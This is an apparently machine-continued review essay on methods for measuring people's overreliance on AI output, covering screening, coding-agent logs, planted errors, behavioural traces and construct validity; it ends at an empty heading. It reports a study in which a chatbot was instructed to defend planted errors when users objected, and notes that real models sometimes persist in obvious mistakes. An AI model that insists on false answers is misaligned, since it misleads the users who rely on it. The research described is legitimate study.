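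PRAIM came closer to observing reliance because its software warned radiologists when they had judged an examination normal but the AI had classified it as highly suspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 3,959 warnings they saw, and these led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected nearly three quarters of the warnings, so they were not simply following the AI. But a warning prompts a second look, and radiologists get no such prompt when the AI misses a cancer, so overreliance could still be common in those cases.

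Researchers could estimate how often radiologists accept the AI's misses by studying interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two rounds of screening. They would need to look up the AI's assessment of each woman's last screening mammogram and have experts judge whether the cancer was already visible. The MASAI researchers reported in 2026 that interval cancers were slightly rarer with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women) than without it (1.76), a difference that could be due to chance. This is reassuring about the programme as a whole, but the overall rate does not separate cancers the AI missed from those it flagged and radiologists dismissed.

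### Acceptance in usage logs

Chatbots and coding agents leave much larger records of use than hospitals do, but those records usually don't show whether the AI was wrong. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and its users keep 900, including 30 of the wrong ones. The log shows an acceptance rate of 90%. An expert who checked the 900 kept outputs would find about 3% of them wrong. The overreliance rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that users kept, is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Calculating it requires checking the rejected outputs as well.

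In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents on public projects. Users kept 59.4% of the code that agents wrote. They interrupted the agent or objected to its work after about half of their prompts, while the agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns. These users were not passive, but some objections supplied information that the agent lacked, so an objection does not always mean that the user found an error.

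In sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the final code, often called "vibe coding", users kept more of its work (65.0%). Baumann and colleagues say this could reflect better output or less scrutiny. Users objected about as often in these sessions as in others, which is some evidence that they were still paying attention. However, an automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded work, compared with 0.12 in code written by people alone.

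The scanner provides some independent evidence of error, which most logs lack. However, the researchers scanned only the code users kept, not the code they discarded, so the results do not give an overreliance rate. Because the researchers reconstructed how each file changed as the agent worked, they could also scan the discarded drafts and calculate what share of the weaknesses users let through. That share would cover only the kinds of fault a scanner can detect.

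Logs can also miss whole sessions. When a programmer abandons everything the agent wrote, the session never enters *SWE-chat*, so the data probably under-represent rejections of the AI's work. A language model rated the success of the recorded sessions at 73.2 out of 100 on average. Baumann and colleagues calculate that this average would fall to 58.6 if 20% of all sessions were abandoned and scored zero. The sample also consists of people who chose to publish their sessions, and about 16% of sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. A larger collection would not necessarily be more representative. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 sessions, but 5,785 of them come from *SWE-chat* and the rest come from programmers who had also made their chat histories public.

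AI companies can study a wider range of users. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used a language model to look for signs of careful use in 9,830 conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot. When Claude produced something such as a document or an app, users gave more detailed instructions but were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points) or point out missing context (by 5.2 points). Polished output may discourage checking. But the researchers acknowledge that users can test an app or show a document to a colleague without telling Claude, so the difference may only mean that people check such work outside the conversation.

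Studies of observed use can count a user's acceptance as evidence that the AI was right. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. A language model judged whether each session had succeeded, using signs such as passing tests, saved code and the user's own confirmation. By the strictest measure, 15% of sessions with apparent novices succeeded, compared with 28% to 33% for more knowledgeable users. But a session could also be judged successful if the user saved faulty code and thanked the agent, so the successes may include some cases of overreliance. The researchers note that they could not observe what happened to the work afterwards.

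Different measures of oversight can also change in opposite directions. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an earlier Anthropic study found that experienced users let the agent act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Yet experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They may have watched the agent more closely instead of routinely approving its steps, or given it tasks that went wrong more often.

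### Harm and regret in real conversations

Some users later write that following the AI was a mistake. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They studied "disempowerment", which they define as holding false beliefs, making value judgements that are not truly one's own, or acting against one's values. This is broader than accepting wrong output, since an AI-drafted message to a partner can be well written and still not express what the sender feels.

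A language model rated how much each conversation could lead to such outcomes, and whether there were signs that it had. The most common severe risk, a distorted view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. There were signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% (roughly 720 conversations), and signs that a user had taken an action their values did not support in 0.018% (roughly 270). Some users had sent messages that the AI wrote and then regretted it, making remarks such as "it wasn't me".

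Sharma and colleagues regard these figures as a probable lower bound, because people who come to regret the AI's advice may never return to say so, and others never realise that it misled them. This is convincing about missed cases, but a classifier can also count harmless conversations by mistake. When the true rate is about 5 in 10,000, a few such mistakes per 10,000 would make the estimate much too high. The researchers checked the classifier against human ratings and found that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human one on a four-level scale, which is a loose standard for counting rare events.

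Asking users whether they were satisfied would not solve the problem, because people who accept a flattering but false claim have no reason to complain about it. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment received more approval than average.

### Planting test errors in live work

Researchers who know where the errors are can measure overreliance during ordinary work. Airports do something similar with threat image projection, in which software occasionally adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. If the screener reports a threat, they see a message that the picture was artificial; if they don't respond in time, the message says they missed it. Supervisors can then calculate what share of the artificial threats each screener catches during real shifts.

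The share of artificial threats a screener detects does not translate directly into the chance of catching a real bomb. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005), Hofer and Schwaninger recommended using a large set of images that represent real threats and accounting for how difficult each image is. They also advised pooling results over time, because a screener sees too few artificial threats in a short period to give a reliable score.

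Staff can also adapt to the tests. They may learn to recognise recurring pictures, or notice that an added object does not lie naturally in the bag. They may report more threats overall, as people did with fake targets in simulated breast screening. This adaptation is welcome if the tests are meant to keep staff alert, but it makes the catch rate a poor measure of how they would perform without the tests.

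A software company could use the same method on AI-written code. Suppose 50 engineers each review 20 changes a week, and the company plants a fault in one change out of 200. If 2% of the AI's changes are already faulty, the planted faults would raise the rate only to about 2.5%. Over 50 working weeks, the company would collect 250 results, enough to estimate the share of planted faults that engineers miss to within about six percentage points. Each engineer would see only about five planted faults, too few to judge individuals fairly.

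Planting a false statement in an AI's answer is harder to justify ethically than showing a screener an artificial bomb, because the statement can spread as soon as the user copies it, while the bomb exists only on the screen. Planted errors are therefore safest where software can stop them. In the code review, the company could block any change with a planted fault from reaching customers and tell the engineer immediately after the decision. Planting errors in a chatbot that gives medical or legal advice to the public would be hard to defend because it has no such barrier.

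Employees should also agree to the tests in advance without knowing when they will occur, as the radiologists did in the study by Evans and colleagues. Staff who fear punishment for every miss may reject good work. A company should therefore record how much correct code its engineers reject and keep test results out of performance reviews.

### Field experiments, diaries and people's own tasks

In a field experiment, people do their normal jobs while researchers randomly vary one condition. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR used this design in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who supplied 246 tasks from projects they already worked on. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task. The programmers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The study measured speed with the tools of early 2025,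 not overreliance, but it shows that people can misjudge AI's effect on work they know well.

In February 2026, METR reported that when it repeated the experiment with newer tools, many programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The remaining tasks were probably those where AI helped least. The same problem affects any study of this type, but studies of overreliance can partly avoid it by letting everyone use the AI and randomising something smaller, such as whether it shows its sources. Researchers could then count the faults that remain in each group's work, for example from later bug reports, although this would miss faults that nobody discovers.

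Workplaces sometimes already differ in ways that researchers can compare. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* uses records from a trial of 1,194,147 women at 46 English centres to study whether the second of two readers should know the first reader's decision. Researchers could make the same comparison with an AI as the first reader. The results would be harder to interpret than those of a randomised experiment, because hospitals that hide the first decision may also differ from the others in staff, equipment or rules.

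A less expensive option is to invite people to bring their own tasks and AI tools to an observed session. They then have the knowledge, habits and reasons to care that participants in most experiments lack. An expert can check the finished work for errors. But every participant receives different AI output, which makes the results hard to compare. Being watched may also make people check the output more than usual.

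Diary studies can reveal checking that logs miss. Participants might receive a message twice a day asking what they last used AI for, whether they checked the answer and how. Someone who phoned a colleague to confirm a figure would appear careless in the chatbot's log but not in the diary. But people cannot report errors they never noticed, and repeated questions about checking may remind them to check. Researchers could address the first problem by asking participants to hand over a random sample of the AI's answers, including ones they rejected, for an expert to check.

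There is still little empirical evidence about overreliance on language models in real use, which Ibrahim and colleagues attribute partly to a lack of valid ways to measure it. They also used language models to identify cases of overreliance in a database of 1,339 AI incidents. Such reports show that people do rely on faulty output, sometimes with serious consequences, but not how often, because users who catch an error rarely report it.

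The software company could make the direct comparison by randomly assigning half of a pool of faults to live reviews and the other half to a laboratory session with the same engineers, and running both with and without a warning. Comparing the overall miss rates would show whether the laboratory reproduces the level seen at work, and comparing the warning's effects would show whether it reproduces the ranking. To compare causes as well, the company could vary the time available for each review in both settings. If shorter reviews raised the miss rate in the laboratory but not at work, the engineers would probably be missing faults for different reasons in the two settings, even if the overall rates matched.

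## Inferring overreliance from clicks, pasting and other logged behaviour

Two engineers can approve the same faulty change for different reasons. One might never have opened the file, while the other read it for ten minutes and wrongly concluded that it was correct. A reminder to look at the code might help the first engineer, but the second probably needs a better test or more knowledge of the system. Since their final decisions are identical, researchers can tell the two cases apart only by studying what each engineer did beforehand.

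Final answers also reveal overreliance too late to prevent an error. Software that could detect it while people were still working could warn them at the right moment without interrupting everyone else. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, give both reasons for studying behavioural traces, the logged records of what users do. They add that people use chatbots in too many ways for researchers to design a separate outcome measure for each. Ibrahim and colleagues make the related point that someone who relies heavily on a model but rarely checks it may be overrelying even if their results look fine.

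Liu and colleagues trace the approach to Rzeszotarski and Kittur, who in 2011 used clicks, scrolls and keypresses to predict how well online workers did their tasks.

### Common traces and what they might mean

Most traces have a usual interpretation and at least one plausible alternative.

| Trace | Usual interpretation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Pasting long passages | Accepting output without review | The person had already read it in the chat window |
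| Editing after pasting | Scrutiny | Adjusting the style or length |
| Scrolling through the task at the start | Careful reading | Looking for the answer box |
| Switching often between chat and task | Depending on the AI at every step | Comparing the two line by line |
| Pausing | Reading or thinking | Looking at a phone |
| Opening a source | Checking the answer | Curiosity about the topic |
| Asking a follow-up question | Doubt | Wanting more of the same |
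| Spending a long time | Effort | Reading slowly |
| Final text that resembles the AI's | Influence of the AI | Both texts answer the same question |
| A large block of text appearing at once | Delegating the work | Pasting one's own draft from another program |

Recording more events does not show which interpretation is right. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025), a study of AI use in data science, describes raw logs as fragments that mean little by themselves and are hard to decipher without a video of the screen. Researchers are also limited to what a program records. *Evolving with AI* (2026), which analyses two years of logs from programming tools, uses the number of characters typed as a proxy for productivity, a measure that does not count useful work such as deleting unnecessary code.

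### From 77 people's logs to five patterns

Liu and colleagues made the most direct attempt to link logged behaviour to overreliance on a chatbot. They recruited 77 people from two universities and gave them 15 minutes for each of three kinds of task. Participants worked in a web browser with the task on one side and a chatbot based on GPT-4 on the other. The researchers planted errors in the chatbot's answers and told it to defend them if participants challenged them.

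| Task | Planted errors | How participants could check | Overreliance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items for survival on the moon or in a desert | A wrong ranking, with plausible reasons | Common sense | How much worse the ranking was with the chatbot than without it |
| Summarise a 700-word article about sneezing | 11 altered details | The article | Share of the 11 errors in the summary |
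| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 false facts, such as wrong ticket prices | A web search | Share of the 20 errors in the plan |

Each participant did the ranking task twice, once with the chatbot and once without. Their rankings were worse with the chatbot, so the planted errors influenced them.

The researchers then looked for behaviour that went with high or low scores:

1. They merged small events, such as successive mouse movements, into larger actions. After they removed incomplete logs, 60 to 70 people remained for each task.
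2. They described each action with 37 numbers, which recorded its type, its time, the page and details such as the length of pasted text.
3. They cut each log into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds, starting a new window every second.
4. They trained autoencoders, neural networks that compress data and then try to reconstruct it, to reduce each window to 64 numbers.
5. They used a clustering algorithm to group similar windows, which produced 154 clusters.
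6. They kept 54 clusters in which people's overreliance scores were similar in the training data and in separate test data. Of these, 18 had unusually high or low scores.
7. They read the 20 most typical windows in each of the selected clusters and interpreted them, with help from participants' short written accounts of their strategies.

This produced five patterns.

| Pattern | Task | With high scores | With low scores |
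|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | One to three times a minute, sometimes followed by edits |
| Reading the task first | Article and trip | Not found | Scrolling through the task page soon after the start |
| Consulting the chatbot | Ranking | Switching to the chatbot for each item | Reading its answer, then ranking many items in a row |
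| Moving and editing | Article | Fast scrolling, then a long copy or paste | Placing the cursor precisely and making small edits |
| Pausing before a prompt | Ranking | A long pause, then typing and deleting in the chat | Not found |

Liu and colleagues link frequent pasting to fast, intuitive thinking, and frequent switching to cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to an external aid. They interpret the pause before a prompt as a sign that people sensed a problem but eventually let the chatbot persuade them. One participant said that the chatbot "convinced me".

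### Thousands of windows from a few dozen people

The logs contain far less independent information than the number of windows suggests. A 15-minute session yields 841 windows of 60 seconds, and neighbouring windows share 59 of their 60 seconds. For the article task, 70 people could therefore supply almost 59,000 windows but only 70 overreliance scores, because each person receives one score for the whole task and it is applied to all their windows. A minute in which someone carefully corrected the chatbot gets the same score as the minute in which they pasted its worst mistake.

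Liu and colleagues called a cluster high or low if its scores differed significantly from those of the other windows in the same task. Suppose a cluster contains 30 windows from each of nine people, and people's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of the cluster's average is about 0.067, because the cluster contains only nine independent scores. A test that treats the 270 windows as independent would use a standard error of 0.012 and would label the cluster high or low about 70% of the time, even if the behaviour were unrelated to overreliance. The real clusters vary in size, so this calculation doesn't show how many of the 18 are false positives.

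In reducing 154 clusters to 54, Liu and colleagues kept a cluster only if a test found no significant difference between its training and test scores, but such a test can easily miss a real difference. With nine people in each set and the same spread of scores, the two averages would have to differ by about 0.2, a fifth of the whole scale, to be significant. Their second filter is better because it limits the difference directly, to less than 0.15. However, they tuned that limit on their own data, and they used the test data to choose the clusters, so those data cannot also provide independent confirmation. They also do not say whether the training and test data came from different people. If the same person's windows appeared in both, their scores would match automatically.

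The researchers could address most of these problems by shuffling the overreliance scores among participants many times and repeating the analysis from the clustering step onwards. If shuffled scores also produced about 18 high or low clusters, the original 18 would be weak evidence of a link between behaviour and overreliance. If they rarely produced more than three or four, the link would be much more credible.

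In the ranking task, Liu and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the least affected participant got 0 and the most affected got 1, which means each person's score depends on who else took part. Suppose the chatbot made people's rankings worse by between 0.5 and 3.5 places per item. Someone whose ranking worsened by 2 places would score 0.5. If another person joined the study and their ranking worsened by 6.5 places, the first person's score would fall to 0.25 with no change in their behaviour. A score of 0 therefore does not mean that someone resisted the errors, and a 0.5 in this task is not comparable with a 0.5 in the other two.

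In those two tasks, the score depends partly on how much people wrote. Someone who pastes the chatbot's description of three attractions without reading it might include 6 of the 20 false facts and score 30%. Someone who covers ten attractions and corrects half of the errors might still include 10 false facts and score 50%. Pasting also copies errors directly into the text, so it will inevitably be linked to this score to some extent, however carefully people read.

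### Other explanations for the five patterns

Participants had reasons other than excessive trust to use the chatbot. The researchers told them to complete the tasks with its help and to take the study seriously, or their pay might be reduced. They also made the tasks hard enough that participants would need the chatbot to finish in time. Participants may therefore have consulted it often partly because they were told to.

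The format of the ranking task could also cause the switching. Someone who studies the chatbot's reasons, decides to follow its ranking and then enters 15 positions one at a time will switch between pages as often as someone who copies the ranking without thinking about it.

Pauses are the most ambiguous logged behaviour. The software recorded any three seconds without input as idle time. Liu and colleagues interpreted idle time between scrolls at the start of a task as part of careful reading, and idle time before a message to the chatbot as hesitation that ended in deference. Both interpretations can be correct because the surrounding actions differ, but the log does not show what people were doing during either pause.

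The messages that followed these pauses included sensible objections, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" The people who sent them had examined the answer and found a real problem, yet they received high overreliance scores, at least partly because the chatbot had been instructed to defend its errors. If it had admitted the mistake, the same behaviour might have counted as low overreliance. Liu and colleagues suggest that these participants noticed a problem but failed to verify the answer elsewhere, although the rules of the ranking task did not allow them to consult outside information.

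Most of the patterns also come from a single task, and only one of them, reading the task first, appeared in two. Frequent pasting on a trip plan may therefore be weak evidence of how someone uses a chatbot to write code or understand a contract. The pattern of pausing before a prompt also comes from just nine people.

### How the researchers defend their choices

Liu and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits, including the effects of time pressure, motivation and expertise. They accept that planted errors do not capture the randomness of a model's own mistakes, but argue that no established method reproduces those mistakes and that pilot participants found the planted ones natural. They defend having the chatbot repeat its errors when questioned by pointing out that real models sometimes persist in obvious errors, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. This shows that such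 conversations happen but not that they are typical, and the meaning of a follow-up question depends on how often a model changes its answer in response.

They chose the tasks because people commonly use chatbots for them, each requires a different way of checking, and the results can be scored. They recognise that all three are low-stakes and that overreliance could look different elsewhere. In creative work, it might make people's writing more alike without adding factual errors. In medicine or law, people might defer to an AI to avoid blame, even when doing so saves no effort.

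The researchers also say they lack "cognitive truth", meaning direct evidence of what participants were thinking. In pilot studies, they asked people to think aloud, but unsupervised participants stopped talking and supervised ones found the task more demanding. When asked afterwards to explain their actions, many participants just repeated what they had done. These are good reasons to leave such methods out of the main study, but they do not make its interpretations any more certain. The study is best used as a source of hypotheses about behaviour for later studies to test.

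### Measuring how much of the AI's text people keep

Other researchers compare the finished text with the AI's output. This requires a baseline, because two people who answer the same question will use some of the same words. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people complete two writing tasks about a short story, with an AI suggestion for only one of the tasks. They compared every response with the suggestion for that task, including responses by people who had not seen it.

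| What the measure compares | Average similarity, suggestion not seen | Average similarity, suggestion seen |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary (shared words ÷ all distinct words) | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| Words and their grammatical roles | 0.025 | 0.042 |
| Meaning | 0.642 | 0.676 |
| Positive or negative tone | 0.040 | 0.092 |

The similarity in meaning between people's answers and the suggestion was 0.676 for those who had seen it and 0.642 for those who had not, a difference that was not statistically significant, so a high score alone is not evidence of heavy borrowing. The clearest change was in tone, which a search for copied sentences would miss. The effects were stronger when the suggestion was a complete answer than when it was an outline, but the two were used in different tasks, which could also explain the difference.

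Welzel and Vincent call what they measured "adoption" and reserve "overreliance" for cases where adoption does harm. The suggestions in their study contained no deliberate errors, and the study did not assess the quality of the writing. A high similarity score could therefore mean that a participant sensibly used good advice.

The timing of text entry can reveal wholesale copying from an AI more easily than ordinary AI use. Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, compared real writing and programming sessions with simulated sessions in which someone pastes nearly all of the work from an AI and then makes light edits. Their classifier identified the simulated sessions almost perfectly and misclassified only 1 of 1,447 real writing sessions. It was much worse at distinguishing writers who used a lot of AI help from those who used little or none. They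 acknowledge that its success on the simulated sessions is partly a result of their design, because they made those sessions contain very large insertions.

They also found that 93% of the characters that writers accepted from an AI remained in the final document, whereas only 14% of the code suggestions that programmers accepted remained unchanged. Programmers may have checked more because faulty code fails when it runs. But the writers had chosen short suggestions, often after pausing to consider them, so keeping the text may have been sensible. The two studies also measured how much was kept in different ways.

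In *TraceMind*, Mei, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether people had taken in the text they kept. They asked 62 people to write an announcement or advertisement with a chatbot, then quizzed them on individual statements in their own drafts. Participants chose the right answer from four options for 74% of 1,187 statements. They did about equally well on statements they had kept word for word (73.7%) and those they had adopted in different words (74.5%).

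Later editing was more informative. People recognised 68% of the adopted statements they never edited, 76% of those edited once and 79% of those revised repeatedly. Editing may have helped them remember, or they may have edited the statements that already interested them. Either way, pasting a sentence is weak evidence that someone did not read it. Recognising a statement also does not show that someone checked it, since a writer can remember the starting time in an announcement without verifying it.

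### Source clicks and follow-up questions

When people use a chatbot to find information, clicking on its sources seems a more direct sign of checking. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 online participants eight difficult factual questions each, with prepared AI answers that were wrong half the time. Four of each person's eight answers included links to sources. Participants opened at least one source for 25.8% of these answers, and 189 participants never opened any.

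Clicking was associated with better answers but did not guarantee them. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they had opened a source and 24% if they had not. The sources were mostly accurate, but some participants who clicked may not have found the relevant passage, or may have read it and still believed the AI. Researchers who count every click as a successful check would miss these cases.

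Participants chose when to click, which may explain part of this gap in accuracy. Kim and colleagues did randomise whether an answer came with sources. Among answers without an explanation, sources reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68%. This is much better evidence than the click data that offering sources helps, but it does not show how much of the benefit came from opening them.

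The click rate also depended on the kind of study. In an earlier think-aloud study, 16 people using ChatGPT clicked on sources 63.8% of the time. Kim and colleagues warn that thinking aloud can change how people behave. A threshold that, for example, counts people as careless if they click less than a third of the time would therefore classify people differently in the two studies.

Follow-up questions are even harder to interpret. Participants in the online experiment could write a question they would like to ask the AI, though they received no reply. For wrong answers without sources, 65% wrote a question when the AI gave no explanation and 28% when it did. They also agreed with the wrong answer slightly more often when it came with an explanation, so fewer questions went with more reliance. In the ranking task used by Liu and colleagues, however, follow-up questions appeared among people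 with high overreliance scores. The results may differ because the chatbot in the ranking task argued back, whereas questions in the online experiment went unanswered.

### Predicting accepted errors and explaining them

A trace can be useful for prediction even if nobody knows why it works. If people who paste whole paragraphs usually end up with more errors, pasting could trigger a warning regardless of whether they were tired, hurried or overconfident. But the prediction has to work for people and tasks not used to develop it. Otherwise, the model may fit only one person's habits or the layout of one task.

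None of these studies fully meets that requirement. Mei and colleagues tested their model only on people it had not been trained on, but they used the same three writing tasks for training and testing. Davalos and Zhang could not split their data by writer, because the data do not identify who wrote each of the 1,447 sessions, which came from only 63 people. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data for a predictive model, although they suggest using their patterns to trigger warnings in real time.

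A model that uses behavioural data should also predict better than one that doesn't. Mei and colleagues measured how often a model ranked a statement the writer recognised above one the writer did not, where guessing would score 50%. A model without behavioural data, which used only features such as the statement's wording, length and position, scored 65%. One that used only ordinary counts of clicks, scrolling, pasting and similar actions scored slightly lower, at 62%. The full model scored 81%, and much of the improvement came from tracking each statement as it moved from the chat to the draft and changed there.

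Even a good detection rule can produce mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Davalos and Zhang report that a simple rule that flags any session with an insertion of more than 511 characters catches 97% of simulated copying and wrongly flags 1.7% of real sessions. Suppose a school applied this rule to 10,000 essays, of which 100 were wholesale copies. It would catch 97 of the copies but also flag about 168 other essays, so nearly two thirds of the flagged essays would not be wholesale copies. Some of those students might have written their essays in another program and pasted them in. Davalos and Zhang therefore say that a flag can be a reason to talk to a student but never proof of misconduct.

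Explaining overreliance requires different evidence from predicting it, because a behaviour that predicts errors may not cause them. Liu and colleagues recommend that software limit scrolling speed when people seem to navigate carelessly. This would help only if fast scrolling made people miss errors. If people scroll fast because they are short of time, the limit would leave them even less time to check. Liu and colleagues also suggest highlighting names and numbers in pasted text. A study could test this by showing the highlights to a randomly chosen half of users and counting the planted errors that remain in each half's work. Adding a third group that sees the same number of highlights at random moments would show whether the highlights work better when the behaviour triggers them.

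The software company from earlier examples could avoid several of these problems by linking what an engineer did in each file to whether they caught the fault planted there, rather than giving them one score for a whole day. It could develop a model with 40 engineers on one product and test it with ten others on a different product. It would have to test the model again after it starts showing warnings, because engineers who learn that a quick approval triggers a warning may leave the file open while they answer email. A long review would then no longer be evidence that anyone had read the code.

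## Validating what logged behaviour is said to show about thinking

A log can show that someone pasted a chatbot's text without editing it, but not whether they read it carefully first. Suppose that 80% of shallow readers paste without editing, that 50% of careful readers do too because the text needs no changes, and that 30% of users are shallow readers. Among 1,000 users, 240 of the 300 shallow readers paste without editing, and so do 350 of the 700 careful ones. The chance that someone who pastes without editing is a shallow reader is therefore

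240 ÷ (240 + 350) = 41%

The paste raises the chance of shallow reading from 30% to 41%, so most people who paste this way have still read carefully.

Poldrack's *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006) calls this "reverse inference", because it reasons backwards from an observation to the mental process that might have produced it. The paper is about brain scans but notes that behavioural data have the same problem. The strength of the inference depends on how much more often the observation occurs with the process than without it. For pasting, that ratio is 80 ÷ 50, or 1.6. Statisticians call this ratio a Bayes factor, and by a common convention values from 1 to 3 are weak evidence, 3 to 10 moderate and above 10 strong.

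Even well-known brain signals can be weak evidence by this standard. Researchers often treat activity in Broca's area, a region at the front of the brain, as a sign that someone is processing language. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, Poldrack found activity in part of this area in 19% of the comparisons that involved language and 8.5% of those that did not, a ratio of 2.3.

What a logged behaviour shows about thinking also depends on how common the mental process is in the task. If a deadline doubled the proportion of shallow readers to 60%, a paste would indicate shallow reading 71% of the time, even if each type of reader pasted as often as before. A company that developed a warning using relaxed work and then used it under deadlines would misjudge how often the warning was right.

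Researchers can sometimes get stronger evidence by defining the logged behaviour more narrowly, just as Poldrack found that activity in a smaller brain region was more informative. Suppose 40% of shallow readers but only 5% of careful ones paste within three seconds of an answer appearing. Shallow readers are then eight times as likely as careful ones to paste this quickly, and such a paste indicates shallow reading 77% of the time. However, this rule misses 60% of shallow readers.

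All these percentages for pasting are invented. To replace them with real ones, researchers need to identify who read shallowly using evidence other than pasting.

### Rival explanations and the predictions that separate them

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, set out how to support a claim about something nobody can observe directly. They imagine a test whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation is enough for predicting sweating, but anyone who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to address other explanations, such as academic ambition. If the scores also match other students' ratings of how tense a person is, but are unrelated to career aims, anxiety becomes the better explanation.

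Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the set of laws that connects a construct to observations and other constructs. A network for shallow reading has to start with a definition, such as adopting a passage without checking its claims against the available evidence. It should then predict results that would differ if something else explained the pasting.

| Explanation for pasting without editing | Possible test | Expected result if the explanation is right |
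|---|---|---|
| Shallow reading | Ask which claims the source contradicts | People who paste this way find fewer contradictions |
| Haste | Remove the deadline | They paste this way less often |
| Low motivation | Pay more for accurate work | They paste this way less often |
| Skill | Switch to an unfamiliar topic | People who were quick and accurate slow down or make more errors |
| Checking elsewhere | Record other windows and ask about phone calls | They had checked the claims before pasting |
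| Text that needs no changes | Supply the same text in the wrong style | They edit more but find no more errors |

Haste and low motivation may cause shallow reading rather than be alternative explanations to it. They still need separate tests, because more time would help a hurried reader but not an indifferent one. Skill and checking the text elsewhere are true alternative explanations, because in both cases the person may know that the text is right.

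This approach resembles what neuroscientists call "forward inference". *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* explains that researchers begin with two theories that predict different patterns and then test which pattern occurs. The result can favour one theory over the other, but both may be wrong.

Cronbach and Meehl warned against offering a plausible story in place of such tests: "Rationalization is not construct validation." They added that researchers whose predictions keep failing cannot maintain their claim about what a test measures. Many researchers never test that claim in a way that could prove it wrong. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular psychological measures are. Similarly, Peh and colleagues note that records of people's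 actions in computer-based tests of digital skills proved informative but needed their own validation.

### Why "System 1" and "System 2" are hard to test

Studies of overreliance often explain behaviour with two labels from psychology. "System 1" refers to fast, intuitive, low-effort thinking, and "System 2" to slow, effortful analysis. Liu and colleagues interpreted their five behavioural patterns by matching each to a theory with similar features.

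The labels "System 1" and "System 2" each combine several properties that need not occur together. An experienced editor may spot a false claim quickly and with little effort, while a novice may think hard for ten minutes and accept it. If researchers attribute fast acceptance to System 1 and slow acceptance to System 2 thinking that ended in deference to the chatbot, the theory fits either result. By Cronbach and Meehl's standard, such a construct is too loosely defined to test.

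Adding a second kind of data may not solve this problem, as a dispute about moral judgement shows. Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered moral dilemmas, and proposed that some dilemmas engage emotion more than others. They also found differences in response times, which they attributed to emotional conflict. Poldrack considered the scans and response times together stronger evidence than the scans alone, provided that the interpretation of the response times was plausible. But *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a later critique of the theory, argues that the theory still depends on reverse inference, because the brain regions involved contribute to many processes.

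Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by making a smaller claim, such as that the participant did not compare the ticket price with the museum's website. This claim is testable, and a designer can use it to decide what to fix. Adding that the participant was using System 1 contributes little unless it leads to a further prediction.

### Agreement between methods, and the question of cause

Two scores from the same log may agree because they share a method rather than because they measure the same state of mind. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, therefore recommended measuring at least two constructs, each with at least two methods. Different methods of measuring one construct should agree ("convergent validity"), and they should agree more closely than measures of different constructs ("discriminant validity").

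One of their examples, from 1937, compared two ways of measuring animals' hunger and thirst, an obstruction box and an activity wheel. Hunger scores from the two devices correlated at 0.48, but hunger and thirst scores from the wheel correlated at 0.87, about as highly as repeated measurements of the same drive with the wheel. The wheel seems to have recorded mainly how active each animal was, whatever the reason.

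Scores calculated from mouse movements may not measure what they are named after. Suppose researchers calculate a "scrutiny" score and a "motivation" score from the same mouse movements, and the two correlate at 0.8, but the scrutiny score correlates at only 0.2 with the number of claims people compared with a source. Both scores probably reflect how much each person moves the mouse.

Campbell and Fiske treated reliability and validity as different degrees of the same thing. Agreement between two very similar methods shows that a score is repeatable, while agreement between very different methods is evidence of what the score measures. Running the same log through two versions of a program therefore tests only repeatability.

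*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) sets a stricter condition, that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. If tight deadlines make people both read less carefully and skip stylistic edits, pasting without editing will correlate with less careful reading and may be a useful warning sign of it. But reading more carefully would not change whether people paste without editing, so by this definition pasting does not measure how carefully they read.

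Researchers following Campbell and Fiske collect correlations between measures, while those following Borsboom and colleagues change how carefully people read and check whether the logged behaviour changes too. Such an experiment is more convincing where it is possible, but researchers first need some agreement between methods to tell whether the reading changed.

### Asking people what they were thinking

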